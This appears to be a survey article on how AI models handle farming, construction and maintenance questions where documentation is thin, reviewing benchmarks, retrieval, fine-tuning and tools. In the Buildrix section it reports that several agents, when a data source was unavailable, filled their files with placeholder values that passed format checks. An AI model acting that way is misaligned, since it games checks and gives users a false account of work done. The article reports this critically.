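*AgroTools* (Ye, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 539 questions about agricultural images. The models had 14 tools for jobs such as counting fruit, measuring the diseased area of a leaf and detecting changes in farmland. The researchers found the models "far from reliable". The models struggled mainly to plan which tools to use, give them valid inputs, recover from errors and combine the results, so their failures are stronger evidence of trouble operating software than of gaps in knowledge of crops.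 Stronger models gained more from the tools than weaker ones did.

Neither test included the strongest models of late 2026. Some other tests, such as the 12,780 questions from *AgriGPT* (2025), were published with models built for farming.

### Answers in English and in local languages

GPT-4o scored 10 points lower in Hindi than in English on the Indian farming exams. It scored 7 to 8 points lower in the other three subjects that Devane and colleagues tested, so most of the gap is not specific to farming. Some of the gap could also be due to difficulty, because the Hindi and English questions came from different sets.

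*Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026) avoids this problem by asking the same questions in each language, though the questions are not specifically about farming. Answers in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew were consistently worse than those in English, Chinese and Brazilian Portuguese. The researchers translated some answers to check whether the language model that graded them was biased. English answers translated into Hindi still scored higher than Hindi answers translated into English, which suggests the Hindi answers were worse in content, not just in wording.

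Farmers may get better advice if software translates their questions into English and translates the answers back. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (2026) reports that most of the services in one initiative work this way. But translation software may not recognise the very local names that farmers often use for pests and diseases, and Gikuyu, a language spoken in Kenya, has no standard writing system.

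Many farmers ask their questions aloud, which adds another source of error. *Benchmarking Automatic Speech Recognition for Indian Languages in Agricultural Contexts* (2026) compared programs that turn farmers' speech into text. Google's program had a word error rate of 16 percent in Hindi and 71 percent in Odia, a language of eastern India, although the Odia recordings were also noisier. A Microsoft program that separates the speakers had a lower rate in Odia, 35 percent.

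The overall error rate can hide the mistakes that matter most to a farmer. Google's program ranked only seventh in Hindi when errors in agricultural terms were weighted more heavily, and programs in all three languages tested often confused the names of crops and pests. If the software writes down the wrong pest name, even a model that can match every pest to the right treatment will recommend the wrong treatment.

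## What tests show in construction

The right answer in construction depends on the place, as it does in farming, but more because of law than soil or pests. Building codes set minimum requirements, and each state or city adopts and amends its own version. Builders also work from drawings, which show what to build on one site and sometimes run to hundreds of sheets that refer to one another. They rely on prices and working practices too, which firms mostly keep private. A model can therefore fail because it never learned a rule, misread a drawing, or was not given the project's requirements.

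### Building codes and their local versions

The International Building Code is a model code, which has no legal force until a government adopts it. The International Code Council's *International Codes-Adoption by State* (2026) lists the adopted edition as 2018 in West Virginia, 2021 in Wisconsin and 2024 in Wyoming. American Samoa uses a different code, dated 1964. In *2027 Building Codes Finalized* (2026), NAHB, the US home builders' association, said it expected the next edition in September 2026 and promised members a list of amendments to recommend to their states and cities.

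Governments also change the rules between editions. Oklahoma adopted the 2015 edition of the code for existing buildings in November 2015, amended its storm shelter requirements two years later, and moved to the 2018 edition in September 2021, according to the state's *International Existing Building Code Adoptions*. Some places weaken the model code, and those that weaken provisions against their main hazards lose their "hazard-resistant" label, according to the *2025 Building Code Adoption Tracking Overview* from FEMA, the US emergency management agency.

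Pages about old rules often stay online, so a model may have learned several versions of the same requirement. It needs the city and the date to pick the right one. Even the International Code Council tells readers to ask the local authority about amendments, and not every authority reports its adoptions to the council.

### Missing text, wrong place or wrong reading

*AECBench* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models, all from 2025 or earlier, on questions about building work in China. AEC stands for architecture, engineering and construction. Engineers wrote most of the 4,800 questions, using building codes, firms' internal documents and licensing exams. The questions cover 23 tasks at five levels: memorising, understanding, reasoning, calculating and applying.

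| Level and task | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4o | Average of nine models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorising: match a term to its definition | 98.0 | 97.5 | 97.3 |
| Memorising: name the code a passage comes from | 87.3 | 67.3 | 73.9 |
| Understanding: a rule in a code's text | 84.0 | 60.1 | 68.6 |
| Understanding: a rule in a code's table | 63.5 | 44.4 | 45.3 |
| Reasoning: a design decision based on text | 82.6 | 60.8 | 69.0 |
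| Reasoning: a design decision based on a table | 53.9 | 39.8 | 41.1 |
| Calculating: building and structural design | 78.8 | 39.7 | 47.7 |
| Applying: check a design against the code | 52.5 | 42.9 | 38.7 |
| Applying: write a preliminary design proposal | 50.3 | 19.3 | 31.3 |

Every row except the last shows the percentage of four-option multiple-choice questions answered correctly. The last row shows a score out of 100 given by DeepSeek-R1, which also graded its own proposals.

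The decline from memorising to applying that Liang and colleagues emphasise is uneven. Models did as well on design decisions based on text as on understanding the text. When the rule was in a table, their scores were 23 points lower on understanding and 28 points lower on design decisions than when it was in text. They averaged 72 percent on calculations for building services such as ventilation, far better than on looking up a figure in a table.

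The researchers then gave the models the tables. When experts described each table in words, average accuracy rose from 45 to 99 percent on understanding and from 41 to 87 percent on design decisions. When GPT-4.1 instead converted images of the tables into web-page code, accuracy rose only to 73 and 68 percent, partly because the conversion garbled tables with merged cells.

Missing text therefore explains between about half and nearly all of the errors on understanding tables, depending on how much of the reading the experts did for the models when they put the tables into words. Even the low estimate is much larger than the share in EngiBench's engineering problems. The result also fits the fact that tables and numbers are lost when developers prepare web pages for training.

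*Towards a Benchmark for Fire Safety Code Interpretation* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested for a different error, applying one place's rules in another. In Hong Kong, the exit door of a room for more than 30 people must open outwards. The International Building Code sets the threshold at 50, so a model that applied that code to a Hong Kong restaurant with 40 customers would accept a door that opens inwards.

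Twelve models answered 400 multiple-choice questions about Hong Kong's fire code, once with Hong Kong named in the instructions and once without. Two of the models ran both with and without extended reasoning, for 14 sets of results. Naming Hong Kong raised average accuracy from 77.8 to 80.3 percent, which removed only about a ninth of the errors. Grok-4 improved the most, from 83.8 to 90.0 percent, but it may have searched the web.

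Location may matter more for specific figures than this average suggests. One published question, about an escape route through a locked storeroom, doesn't test local knowledge, because such a route would be unsafe in any country. GPT-5 also drafted the questions before Hong Kong architects and a fire engineer corrected them, so the test may miss local rules that models have never learned.

Models did worse when they had to write an answer. Hong Kong professionals rated five models on open-ended questions and gave the best, Claude Opus 4.5, an average of 66 out of 100 for accuracy and 79 for clarity. All five scored higher for clarity than for accuracy. An answer that left out critical information still earned 60 for accuracy, and one with invented content earned 30, so a score of 66 does not mean that two-thirds of the answers were right.

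Some of these errors may reflect disagreement about what the code means, which having the full text would not settle. The researchers dropped 32 of the 100 open-ended questions because the experts' ratings differed too much, and they note that even Hong Kong's Buildings Department may interpret the same rule in different ways.

### Reading drawings

Floor plans show most doors and windows as symbols but often label rooms in words. In *AECV-Bench*, Kondratenko, Birhane and colleagues (2026) had ten models count doors, windows and rooms on 120 floor plans. For four of the models, the table gives the share of plans on which each count was exactly right.

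| Model | Doors (%) | Windows (%) | Bedrooms (%) | Toilets (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 39 | 34 | 89 | 82 |
| GPT-5.2 | 28 | 27 | 91 | 76 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 16 | 16 | 91 | 76 |
| GLM-4.6V | 9 | 3 | 79 | 82 |

Gemini's door counts were off by 15 percent on average, or three doors on a plan with 20. That could be acceptable for a first cost estimate, but not for ordering doors. Some of the errors may be explained by the counting rules, under which a double door counted as two doors, sliding doors as windows, and adjacent windows without a gap as one window.

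A second part of the test had 192 questions about 21 drawings. The best models read text correctly up to 95 percent of the time, but scored between 60 and just under 80 percent on questions about where things are in relation to each other, and did worst on counting. Models seem to have similar trouble with mechanical drawings.

*MMArch* (Du, An and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can draw an engineering conclusion from a figure, such as a graph of how a beam bends under load. Its 1,212 questions use figures from research papers in architecture and civil engineering. In July 2026, GPT-5.5 scored highest of 18 models, with 51.7 percent, followed by Claude Opus 4.8 with 51.1. MiniMax M3, the best open model, scored 29.9 percent. Qualified architects and engineers averaged 94.6 percent. GPT-5.5's scores ranged from 42 percent in computational design to 61 in spatial analysis, with 58 in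 structural engineering.

The 43-point gap between GPT-5.5 and the experts exaggerates the difference in everyday work. The researchers discarded any question that a test model got right in at least five of eight attempts, but they did not discard questions that people find easy.

Du and colleagues sorted all the models' errors by cause:

| Cause | Share of errors (%) |
|---|---|
| Combined correct readings wrongly | 35.8 |
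| Applied the wrong engineering principle | 21.7 |
| Misread the figure, for example by following the wrong curve | 20.3 |
| Found the right quantity but misread its value or sign | 14.5 |
| Gave an answer that contradicted its own analysis | 7.7 |

Misreading accounts for about 35 percent of the errors, more than missing principles do. In one case, a model read a force of −142 kilonewtons as +138. The size is nearly right, but the sign tells an engineer whether a part is being squeezed or stretched. The largest group of errors occurs after the model has read the values. One model extracted every value correctly, then left a thermal resistance out of the sum and got 60 millimetres instead of 80. These shares combine the errors of all 18 models, so the weaker models affect them most because they make more errors.

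### Estimating

*CEQuest* (Wu, Wang and Liu, 2025) tested five models on 164 questions about estimating and the conventions of construction drawings. GPT-4.1 scored 75.4 percent, followed by Llama 3.3 (65.4), Phi4 (64.0), LLaVA (62.6) and Gemma 3 (61.8). Guessing would score about a third, because 63 of the questions are true-or-false and the rest have three to six options. With so few questions, each score has a standard error of more than 3 points, so the differences among the last four models could easily be chance.

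One question was how much concrete to order for a slab with a calculated volume of 5.33 cubic yards. GPT-4.1, Phi4 and LLaVA chose 5, the nearest whole number. Estimators round up, because ordering 5 would leave the crew about 9 cubic feet short even before waste. The calculation was easy, but these three models didn't apply a habit that anyone who has ordered concrete would know. Gemma 3, the smallest model, got it right, so one question is weak evidence of which models know the trade.

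The questions come from textbooks, guides and teaching practice, so they don't test the part of estimating that relies on a firm's private data. A contractor's bid depends on what its crews achieved on earlier jobs and what its suppliers charge this month. A model cannot have learned these figures unless the firm published them.

### Finding mistakes in project documents

*AEC-Bench* (Mankodiya, Gallik and colleagues, 2026), which is unrelated to AECBench, tested models on whole tasks with real project documents. Architects and engineers planted errors, such as a reference to a detail that does not exist, in drawings from public projects. The models worked as agents, meaning they could open and search files and write programs to process them.

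Three of the four researchers work at Nomic, a company that sells AI software to architecture, engineering and construction firms. They tested the agents with standard tools alone and with Nomic's tools added, which break drawings into searchable text, layout and references. The table gives average scores out of 100 for GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 on six of the nine kinds of task.

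| Task | Number of tasks | Standard tools | With Nomic's tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the right file, sheet and detail | 12 | 75.0 | 93.8 |
| Answer a technical question about a detail | 14 | 46.4 | 78.6 |
| Find conflicts between drawings and specifications | 16 | 38.5 | 59.3 |
| Find broken references between sheets | 51 | 74.6 | 71.6 |
| Check notes against the parts they point to | 14 | 25.0 | 28.6 |
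| Check a contractor's product documents | 36 | 12.6 | 19.5 |

The software around a model can matter as much as the choice of model. Claude Opus 4.6's score on technical questions rose from 35.7 to 78.6 with Nomic's tools. The tools mainly helped agents find the right page. Average scores across the four models rose on six kinds of task and fell slightly on three.

*AEC-Bench* (2026), Nomic's announcement of the results, calls retrieval the main bottleneck, which is also the problem Nomic's product addresses. The scores support this for some tasks, and anyone can check them because Nomic published the data and code. But each agent tried each task only once, so a gain of 19 points on 12 tasks means about two more successes per agent.

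Better search helped little on tasks that require seeing the drawing. When an agent had to check whether a note matched the part at the end of its pointer line, it caught nearly every error that was visible from the text alone, but earned only 5 percent of the marks when it had to follow the line. The agents did look at the pages, and those built on OpenAI's models converted drawings to images in 96 percent of their runs.

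Checking a contractor's product documents was hardest, with a best score of 23.1. Agents reported many problems that did not exist. A reviewer has to judge which differences from the specification matter, and professionals can disagree about that.

### Agents compared with engineers

*Buildrix* (Jiang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with the engineers who originally did the same projects. The pilot has eight tasks, five of them about running and controlling buildings. Typical tasks are fitting a thermal model to measurements or predicting how many people will be in a building the next day. None of the tasks involves a building site, and most are close to programming and data analysis, where models are strong.

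| | Engineers | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Average score (out of 100) | 84 | 78 |
| Met every requirement (%) | 100 | 79 |
| Time per task | 8 to 160 hours | 9 minutes on average |
| Average cost per attempt | Not given | $0.58 |

The agents used six models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison of quality is uneven. Engineers met every requirement because the researchers accepted only tasks on which the engineer's own work passed. On two tasks, the pass mark was close to the engineer's result, so the engineers scored only 27 and 56. They must have averaged about 98 on the other six.

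The agents needed clear instructions to do this well. They averaged 27 points and succeeded 5 percent of the time when they worked from the engineers' first requests. After a language model questioned the engineers and rewrote the requests, the agents averaged 75 points on the same tasks and succeeded 76 percent of the time. Many of the early failures were formatting errors. Nine Claude runs collected the right weather data but failed because they left out coordinate columns that nobody had asked for. A colleague would probably have added the columns in a minute, so the score of 27 understates the agents' engineering ability.

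The agents' time and cost figures exclude clarifying the request, which took the engineer a median of 65 minutes. Even with that time added, the agents were much faster than the engineers, though someone still has to check the results. When a simulator or data source was unavailable, several agents filled their files with placeholder values. On the weather data task, agents did this in nine runs, which passed the format checks and scored 50.

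When the researchers also gave the agents the engineers' advice on how to do each task, the average score fell from 77 to 74 and the success rate from 79 to 68 percent. On one task, modelling a heat pump, 15 of 18 agents given the engineer's method followed it and scored 94.4. Eleven runs that examined the model's errors at each outdoor temperature found an operating mode that the engineer had missed, and scored at least 99.5. The advice may have narrowed the agents' search, so the drop in scores does not show that they had nothing left to learn.

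### How much of the weakness is missing knowledge

In Buildrix, agents with clear requests failed 30 times. Only 6 of those failures came from a weak engineering method, while 11 came from problems with the software environment and most of the rest were slips such as wrong units. Applying the wrong principle caused a similar share of MMArch errors, about one in five. Missing knowledge thus seems to be a minor cause of failure when a model is given the relevant data or figures. Vision and combining evidence matter more with drawings, and clear requirements matter more in whole jobs.

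A model can also fail to use information it can recall. Liang and colleagues describe one that repeatedly gave the wrong earthquake-resistance grade when writing a full design proposal, but the right grade when asked directly.

Code tables are the clear exception, because supplying their contents removed at least half of the errors in understanding them. Missing knowledge is probably also the main problem with city amendments and a firm's own prices, but none of these tests covers either. A simple way to test amendments would be to ask a model the same question, such as what rating a corridor door needs, for 50 cities that have amended the code differently, first without each city's rules and then with them.

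## Supplying missing knowledge through retrieval, further training and tools

If a model lacks a city's amendments to its building code, developers can search for them and add them to the model's input, train the model further on them, or let it query a database that contains them. All three methods require that someone has recorded the amendments. Unrecorded knowledge, such as how a bolt feels to a mechanic just before its thread strips, must first be written down or measured.

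### How retrieval works

Retrieval has four steps:

1. Indexing: a program extracts the text of the documents, splits it into passages and stores them.
2. Search: the program compares the question with every passage and ranks the passages.
3. Selection: it passes the few highest-ranked passages to the model.
4. Answering: the model reads them and writes a reply.

Retrieval helped most with rare facts in the trivia tests by Kandpal and colleagues, but retrieving from Chinese Wikipedia improved results only slightly on the *AgriEval* farming exam. The gain depends on having the right documents and on every step of the retrieval process working.

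### Scanned pages and tables

Many older manuals exist only as scans, so a program has to convert the images to text before anyone can search the manuals. *Revise*, a 2026 paper on correcting scanned text, explains that misread words become misspellings, which distort the word counts that search programs use. If "torque" becomes "torgue", a keyword search for "torque" can miss the passage.

Recognizing a document's characters correctly is not enough to answer questions about it either. Sun, wangdexian and colleagues (2026), in *When Good OCR Is Not Enough*, ran ten text-recognition programs on 570 documents from industry and then asked questions about the contents. The table gives averages for four kinds of document.

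| Kind of document | Transcription score (%) | Questions answered correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarked pages | 80.5 | 90.2 |
| Tables that continue across pages | 40.7 | 63.8 |
| Very wide pages, such as project timelines | 28.1 | 49.1 |
| Pages whose formatting carries meaning | 82.9 | 52.8 |

A model can often guess a word hidden by a watermark from the words around it, but it cannot recover a strikethrough that the transcription leaves out. In one contract, someone had struck out "ninety (90)" and written "sixty (60)", but the transcription kept both numbers without the strikethrough. The same could happen to a torque figure that a mechanic has crossed out and corrected in a workshop manual. Sun and colleagues deliberately chose difficult documents, so these scores are lower than a typical archive would give. Tidy test documents bias scores upward. *RAG-TESTER* (2026) found substantially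 more failures with real PDFs than with generated ones.

Developers can skip the transcription and show the model an image of the page, but then the model has to read the table itself. *Table Comprehension in Building Codes using Vision Language Models and Domain-Specific Fine-Tuning* (Aqib, Hamza and colleagues, 2025) tested five open models on pages from Canada's national building code. The models answered 19 to 42 percent of 100 questions correctly. One question asked how much hot water a house draws at 11 a.m., and two models gave the 10 a.m. figure from the neighbouring column. Scores dropped to between 8 and 39 percent when GPT-4.1 first converted the tables into a text format. The models were small, with 2 to 11 billion parameters, so leading models would probably do much better.

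### Everyday words and technical terms

A keyword search ranks passages by the words they share with the question. An embedding search uses a model to turn the question and each passage into lists of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, so the search looks for the passage whose list is closest to the question's. In principle, it can connect "leaves turning yellow" with a page about wilt disease that never uses those words.

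It often failed to do so in Bengali. *Where Does Retrieval Fail?* (Reza, Maria and Nimi, 2026) tested both methods on official farming guides from Bangladesh. The table shows how often the right passage was among the first ten results.

| Questions | Keyword search (%) | Embedding search (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Farmers' everyday wording | 52.3 | 9.3 |
| Formal questions about safety | 53.9 | 97.0 |
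| Formal questions about other facts | 47.8 | 48.9 |
| All questions, translated into English | 0.4 | 42.5 |

Reza and colleagues point out that farmers describe symptoms, while the guides use scientific names. Only 3.5 percent of the names in the right passages appeared in the farmers' questions. But keyword search found more than half of the same passages, so missing names cannot fully explain the 9.3 percent. The scoring was also strict, counting only one passage as right per question even if another gave the same advice.

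*STELLA* (2026), a test on aerospace documents, found the opposite pattern. When questions avoided technical terms, the score for keyword search fell by about 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the score for the best embedding model fell by only 0.11. Neither method is therefore a safe choice for lay questions in every language and field, and a developer has to test both with questions that users have asked.

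Many systems combine the two rankings. Reza and colleagues scored each passage by

1 / (60 + rank in keyword search) + 1 / (60 + rank in embedding search)

A passage that ranks 10th in both searches scores 0.0286, higher than the 0.0255 for a passage that ranks 1st in one and 50th in the other. Combining the searches found the right passage for 53.9 percent of the Bengali questions, compared with 50.6 percent for keywords alone. Settings mattered far more, since choosing the wrong mode in Google's embedding model cut its success rate from 46.4 to 6.3 percent. A developer who saw only that result might have concluded that the guides were useless.

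Another option is to train the search model on text from the field. *Towards Building General Purpose Embedding Models for Industry 4.0 Agents* (2025) reports that ready-made models did poorly on industrial questions, so the researchers collected about 22,000 passages from Wikipedia and research papers for further training. *SuSi-RAG* (2026), a system for factory maintenance, instead searches a network of linked information. It ranked the right document first for 25 of 26 questions, compared with 16 for a standard embedding search.

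### The wrong page or the wrong edition

*Reducing Technician Search Burden* (Ha, Islam and colleagues, 2026) describes a retrieval system for the 961-page maintenance manual of the Cessna 172, a light aircraft. The system searches images of the pages, so the manual doesn't have to be transcribed. It ranked the right page first for 69 percent of 400 questions and in the top five for 93 percent. For questions about diagrams, the figures were 47 and 84 percent. Maintenance specialists reviewed the questions, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote them from the manual, so a technician who uses different words from the manual might get worse results.

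One search error led to dangerous advice. When asked how to remove a radio antenna, the system found the diagram on page 338 but not the instructions on page 337. Working from the diagram, GPT-4.1 made up a procedure that began with disconnecting the cable and left out the manual's first step, turning off the master switch. Automatically adding the pages before and after each result would have prevented this error.

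Ha and colleagues measured how closely the answers resembled the manual's in meaning, and the average similarity was 87 percent. This score doesn't measure how many answers were right, because an answer can closely resemble the correct one and still omit the master switch.

Superseded editions cause a different problem, because the right and wrong passages are nearly identical. *VersionRAG* (Stuhlmann, Mathitharan and colleagues, 2025) tested retrieval on 355 versions of five amended UK laws. Plain retrieval answered 21 to 26 percent of the questions correctly, depending on the model. Accuracy rose to 68 to 75 percent with a system that recorded the order of the versions, stored the changes between them and searched only the relevant version.

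Most of this improvement probably doesn't require elaborate software. On manuals for computer programs, GPT-5.4 mini answered 40.5 percent of questions with plain retrieval, 85.5 percent with a simple filter for document and version, and 94.4 percent with the full system. Retrieval from building codes would need to filter by edition and city. *Fine-Tuning General-Purpose Large Language Models for Agricultural Applications* (2026) similarly recommends that every entry in a farming index include its source, date and region, but it does not test its proposed method.

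### What no document contains

Retrieval cannot find information that nobody wrote down. Stuhlmann and colleagues state this formally for questions about when a feature first appeared in a program. If the manual for version 3.13 describes a feature and the manual for 3.12 does not mention it, the feature first appeared in 3.13, but that fact may not be written on any page.

Their system answered many such questions by comparing consecutive versions in advance and storing the differences, which raised GPT-5.4 mini's accuracy on them from 59 to 86 percent. It can identify the exact version in which a change happened only if the versions immediately before and after the change survive. When the researchers kept just 26 percent of the versions, the system identified the exact version for 20 percent of a smaller set of questions, down from 82 percent. It could still usually narrow the change to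 the interval between two surviving versions. A program can therefore sometimes infer a fact that nobody wrote down, but its precision is limited by which records survive.

Maintenance manuals leave out a lot that mechanics know. Ha and colleagues note that manuals typically don't specify common tools, such as which size of wrench a job needs, and that technicians fill these gaps from experience. Better search of the Cessna manual will not supply the wrench size, and a library of farming guides will not show how much nitrogen is in a particular field this spring.

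### Further training on farm advice

Fine-tuning stores information in the model's weights, so the model needs no documents when it answers. Singh and colleagues at Digital Green fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on advice for farmers in the Indian state of Bihar. They started with the most common fifth of question types, which made up 70 percent of the questions to their chat service. Four experts with 5 to 10 years of experience scored and corrected draft answers from language models, and two reviewers independently scored a fifth of the drafts. This produced 11,966 answers containing 110,723 separate facts.

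The training method, called LoRA, keeps each original table of weights W and learns a small correction:

W′ = W + A × B

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds 16.8 million weights. With the setting Singh and colleagues used, A and B together hold about 66,000 weights, or 0.4 percent as many. The trained model lists the relevant facts, and a second model turns the list into friendly advice with safety warnings.

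After training, GPT-4o mini's answers included 50.3 percent of the experts' facts, up from 26.2 percent, but the share of its statements that matched those facts fell from 64.3 to 53.3 percent. Singh and colleagues accept this loss because they consider a missing dose or precaution riskier than a slightly imprecise recommendation. Four agronomists compared answers to 308 questions without knowing which model wrote them, and preferred the trained model's answers 66 percent of the time. Only one agronomist judged each question, and they could not declare a tie.

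The researchers report an 85 percent cost reduction compared with GPT-4, but the saving comes from using a smaller model. Untrained GPT-4o mini costs the same per answer as the trained version and matched GPT-4's combined F1 score of about 37 percent. Training raised its score to 51.8 percent. The cost comparison also leaves out the experts' time.

Some of the gain may come from facts already stored in the model. Singh and colleagues cite research suggesting that models hold about 40 percent more factual knowledge than normally appears in their answers. The training also showed the model how much detail the experts wanted. Asking the original model directly about each fact it left out would help separate new knowledge from better recall.

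Singh and colleagues did not compare fine-tuning with retrieval. They suggest fine-tuning for places with poor internet connections, but GPT-4o mini needs a connection because it runs on OpenAI's servers, and Llama 3 8B, which can run locally, hardly improved. Pesticide approvals and pests' resistance can change within one to three years, and replacing a document in a retrieval system is easier than retraining a model. Developers can also edit single facts in a model's weights, but Badhe and colleagues report that repeated edits can damage related facts and general reasoning.

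Further training can also teach a skill. Aqib and colleagues fine-tuned their models on 400 questions about tables in the Canadian code, which raised one model's score from 20 to 41 percent and the best model's from 42 to 48. The test tables came from the same code, so the models may have learned its layout more than how to read tables in general.

### AgriGPT and its own test

*AgriGPT* (2025) trained Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, on far more material. Its 342,000 questions and answers were drawn from about 182,000 research papers, 591 books, public question collections and 1,000 prompts written by experts, and DeepSeek-R1 wrote or revised the answers. The same group built the test, AgriBench-13K, with the same software. They removed test questions that resembled the training questions, but the two sets could still share a writing style and DeepSeek-R1's mistakes.

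Another language model, Qwen2.5-72B, graded the answers. *AgriGPT* scored 23.2 out of 35, Qwen2.5-Max 22.3 and GPT-4o 22.0. On correctness alone, *AgriGPT* scored 3.59 out of 5 to Qwen2.5-Max's 3.53. A lead this small on the group's own test is weak evidence that the model knows more about farming.

The researchers also measured the effects of training and retrieval separately, using BLEU, a score for how many short word sequences an answer shares with the reference. Training raised the score from 12.5 to 16.3. Retrieval alone raised it to 13.4, and adding retrieval after training raised it only to 16.4. These scores may understate the value of retrieval, because BLEU rewards familiar phrasing, which training on similar answers teaches directly. An exam written by another group would be a fairer test of both.

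### Tools in place of recall

When a model uses a tool, it writes a request, a program carries it out, and the result is added to the model's input. For example, a pesticide database could take a product, crop, pest, country and date and return the permitted dose. If the product is not registered, the database returns nothing, while a model relying on memory might still produce a plausible dose. But the database cannot help if the model has misidentified the pest.

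Calculators remove arithmetic errors but not errors in the numbers that people enter. The sag of a simply supported beam under an even load is

sag = 5 × w × L⁴ / (384 × E × I)

where w is the load per metre, L the span, E the stiffness of the material and I a measure of the beam's shape. If a builder enters a span of 4.0 metres and the real span is 4.2, the beam will sag 22 percent more than the calculator predicts, because 1.05⁴ is about 1.22. No amount of computing will reveal the mistake. Someone has to measure the gap again.

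With a simulator, a model can test a proposed design instead of relying on its memory of what usually works. This helped OpenAI's o3 considerably on the EngDesign tasks. A simulator still needs the right loads and materials as inputs, and it cannot resolve conflicts between design aims. The model also has to operate the tools correctly, which was the main difficulty in the *AgroTools* test.

### Writing down what is missing

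Digitising existing manuals is the easiest way to create usable text, though the text still needs checking. Reza and colleagues used a language model to convert 284 official PDFs into 2,882 short entries. A second model compared the entries with the source and sent 283 back for correction. Agricultural experts then checked 200 entries for lost details, such as doses, and wrong terminology, and corrected 12. If the unreviewed entries have the same error rate, about 160 of them still need correction. The developers prevented language-model errors in the source and page numbers by having an ordinary program fill them in.

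When no manual exists, developers can pay experts to correct a model's draft answers, as Singh and colleagues did. Starting from real questions means the experts spend their time on what farmers want to know, and each correction shows what the model lacked. If each review took ten minutes, the 11,966 answers would take about 2,000 hours, roughly one person's working year, before any double-checking. Finding the experts may be harder than finding the money. Badhe and colleagues describe relying on people with rare knowledge as a bottleneck, and only a few mechanics may recognize a fault that occurs in one old tractor.

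Interviews can bring out knowledge that experts would not think to include in an answer. An interviewer would probably learn more by discussing one repair than by asking for general rules. A mechanic who can't explain how to diagnose vibration may remember which check identified the fault last time, and what would have pointed to a different one. Recordings of people at work are another source, and Digital Green already uses transcripts of its farming videos. Some skills may be impossible to put into words. For example, a sensor that records torque as a bolt turns could capture how it feels when a thread is about to strip better than any description.

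### Whether synthetic text adds knowledge

Developers can also have a model write new training text. Whether this adds knowledge depends on what the writing model has to work from and which model learns from the result. When DeepSeek-R1 turns a research paper into questions and answers, the text can contain facts that neither DeepSeek-R1 nor the model in training knew. When it works only from a short prompt, it can pass its own knowledge to a smaller model such as Qwen3-8B, but it cannot supply a torque figure that it never learned. Information theory puts this as

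I(fact; text) ≤ I(fact; model)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. Text written from a model alone can reveal no more about the fact than the model itself does.

Such text can still be useful. Restating a manual's figure in a hundred ways gives a model the repeated exposure it needs to learn the figure. A model can also write worked beam calculations that no document contains, and a program can check them.

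Badhe and colleagues warn that repeated training on model-generated text erases rare knowledge, because some rare facts never appear in that text. For example, suppose 1 percent of a model's statements about a bolt give the unusual figure for one engine. The chance that 100 generated statements never mention that figure is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. If that happens, a new model trained only on those statements could not learn it.

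Singh and colleagues compared training sets with different amounts of synthetic material:

| Training data for GPT-4o mini | Experts' facts included (%) | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.2 | 37.2 |
| 12,000 expert-checked examples | 50.3 | 51.8 |
| 42,000 mixed examples | 39.3 | 45.5 |
| 62,000 mixed examples | 23.6 | 33.0 |
| 130,000 mixed examples | 43.8 | 52.7 |

Training on the set of 62,000 examples made the model worse, and even 130,000 mixed examples were only slightly better than the 12,000 from experts. The researchers suspect that a moderate amount of lower-quality text makes the model's answers less like the experts', while a large amount lets it learn the common patterns despite the noise. The comparison can't confirm this because the sets differ in size and sources. It does suggest that a developer with a few thousand good expert answers should test the model on them before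 adding synthetic ones.

### Which remedy fits which cause

| Cause of weakness | Remedy most likely to help | What remains unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| The fact is rare in public text | Retrieval from the document that gives it | Facts that no document gives |
| The text is private or sold | Retrieval from licensed or company documents | Records the owner will not share |
| The model has stored the fact but leaves it out | Reasoning before answering, fine-tuning | Facts it never learned |
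| Nothing checks the answer automatically | Calculators and simulators | Wrong measurements, conflicting aims |
| Practitioners hold the knowledge as tacit skill | Interviews, expert corrections, sensors | Skill that nobody can describe or measure |
| The answer varies by place or date | Databases, or retrieval filtered by place and edition | Unpublished local rules, conditions on site |
| The model misreads tables or scans | Better transcription, training on page images | Details missing from the scan |

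## Deciding whether to deploy a model where documentation is thin

Most benchmarks take their questions from exams, textbooks or published guides, so a high score mainly shows how well a model handles what people have already written down. According to the Center for Digital Agriculture (2026) at the University of Illinois, AI AgriBench, a test of farm advice, uses questions from the publications of US university extension services, which advise farmers. A good score is weak evidence of how well a model will advise on a crop or district that no such publication covers. Its developers call technical knowledge "one key piece of the puzzle" in judging an advisory service.

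Users in thinly documented fields also have more trouble noticing a model's errors. A programmer can run the code, but a farmer who asks for a pesticide dose may have no local guide to check the answer against and may wait weeks to see the result. Even then, the farmer may not be able to tell whether the dose or the weather caused a poor harvest.

User surveys can't replace accuracy tests. In 60 Decibels' *Digital Green Farmer.Chat Study* (2025), 90 percent of 450 Kenyan farmers reported no challenges with Digital Green's chat service. A farmer who had been told a plausible but wrong dose could easily have been one of them.

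A long run of good advice can also mislead users. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese farmer kills 25 acres of crops*, an August 2026 article based on a Taiwanese news story, describes a 67-year-old farmer who distrusted an AI app at first but came to trust it after months of useful advice. Without checking with anyone, he then sprayed a mixture the app recommended, and his sesame seedlings died the next day. The mixture included a herbicide used to kill broadleaf weeds among soybeans, and sesame is also a broadleaf plant.

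### A local test

An organisation that wants to deploy a model can test it on its own users' questions. These should be a random sample of real requests, such as phone calls, chat messages or repair orders, because questions that experts invent tend to be clearer and more complete. Singh and colleagues also gave priority to unusual topics and to questions on which their model had low confidence. These extra questions help find weaknesses, but the tester should score them separately because they would distort the estimate of how often users get a wrong answer.

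Practitioners from the area should write the reference answers before they see the model's. Correcting a model's draft is faster, but practitioners may overlook plausible errors that they would be unlikely to make themselves. Two practitioners should answer some of the questions independently, and a senior colleague should settle any disagreements. If two methods are acceptable, the answer key should include both. If the right answer depends on a missing detail, such as the crop's growth stage, the key should say that the model has to ask for it.

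The score should subtract points for wrong answers but not for abstentions, because a test that counts only correct answers rewards guessing.

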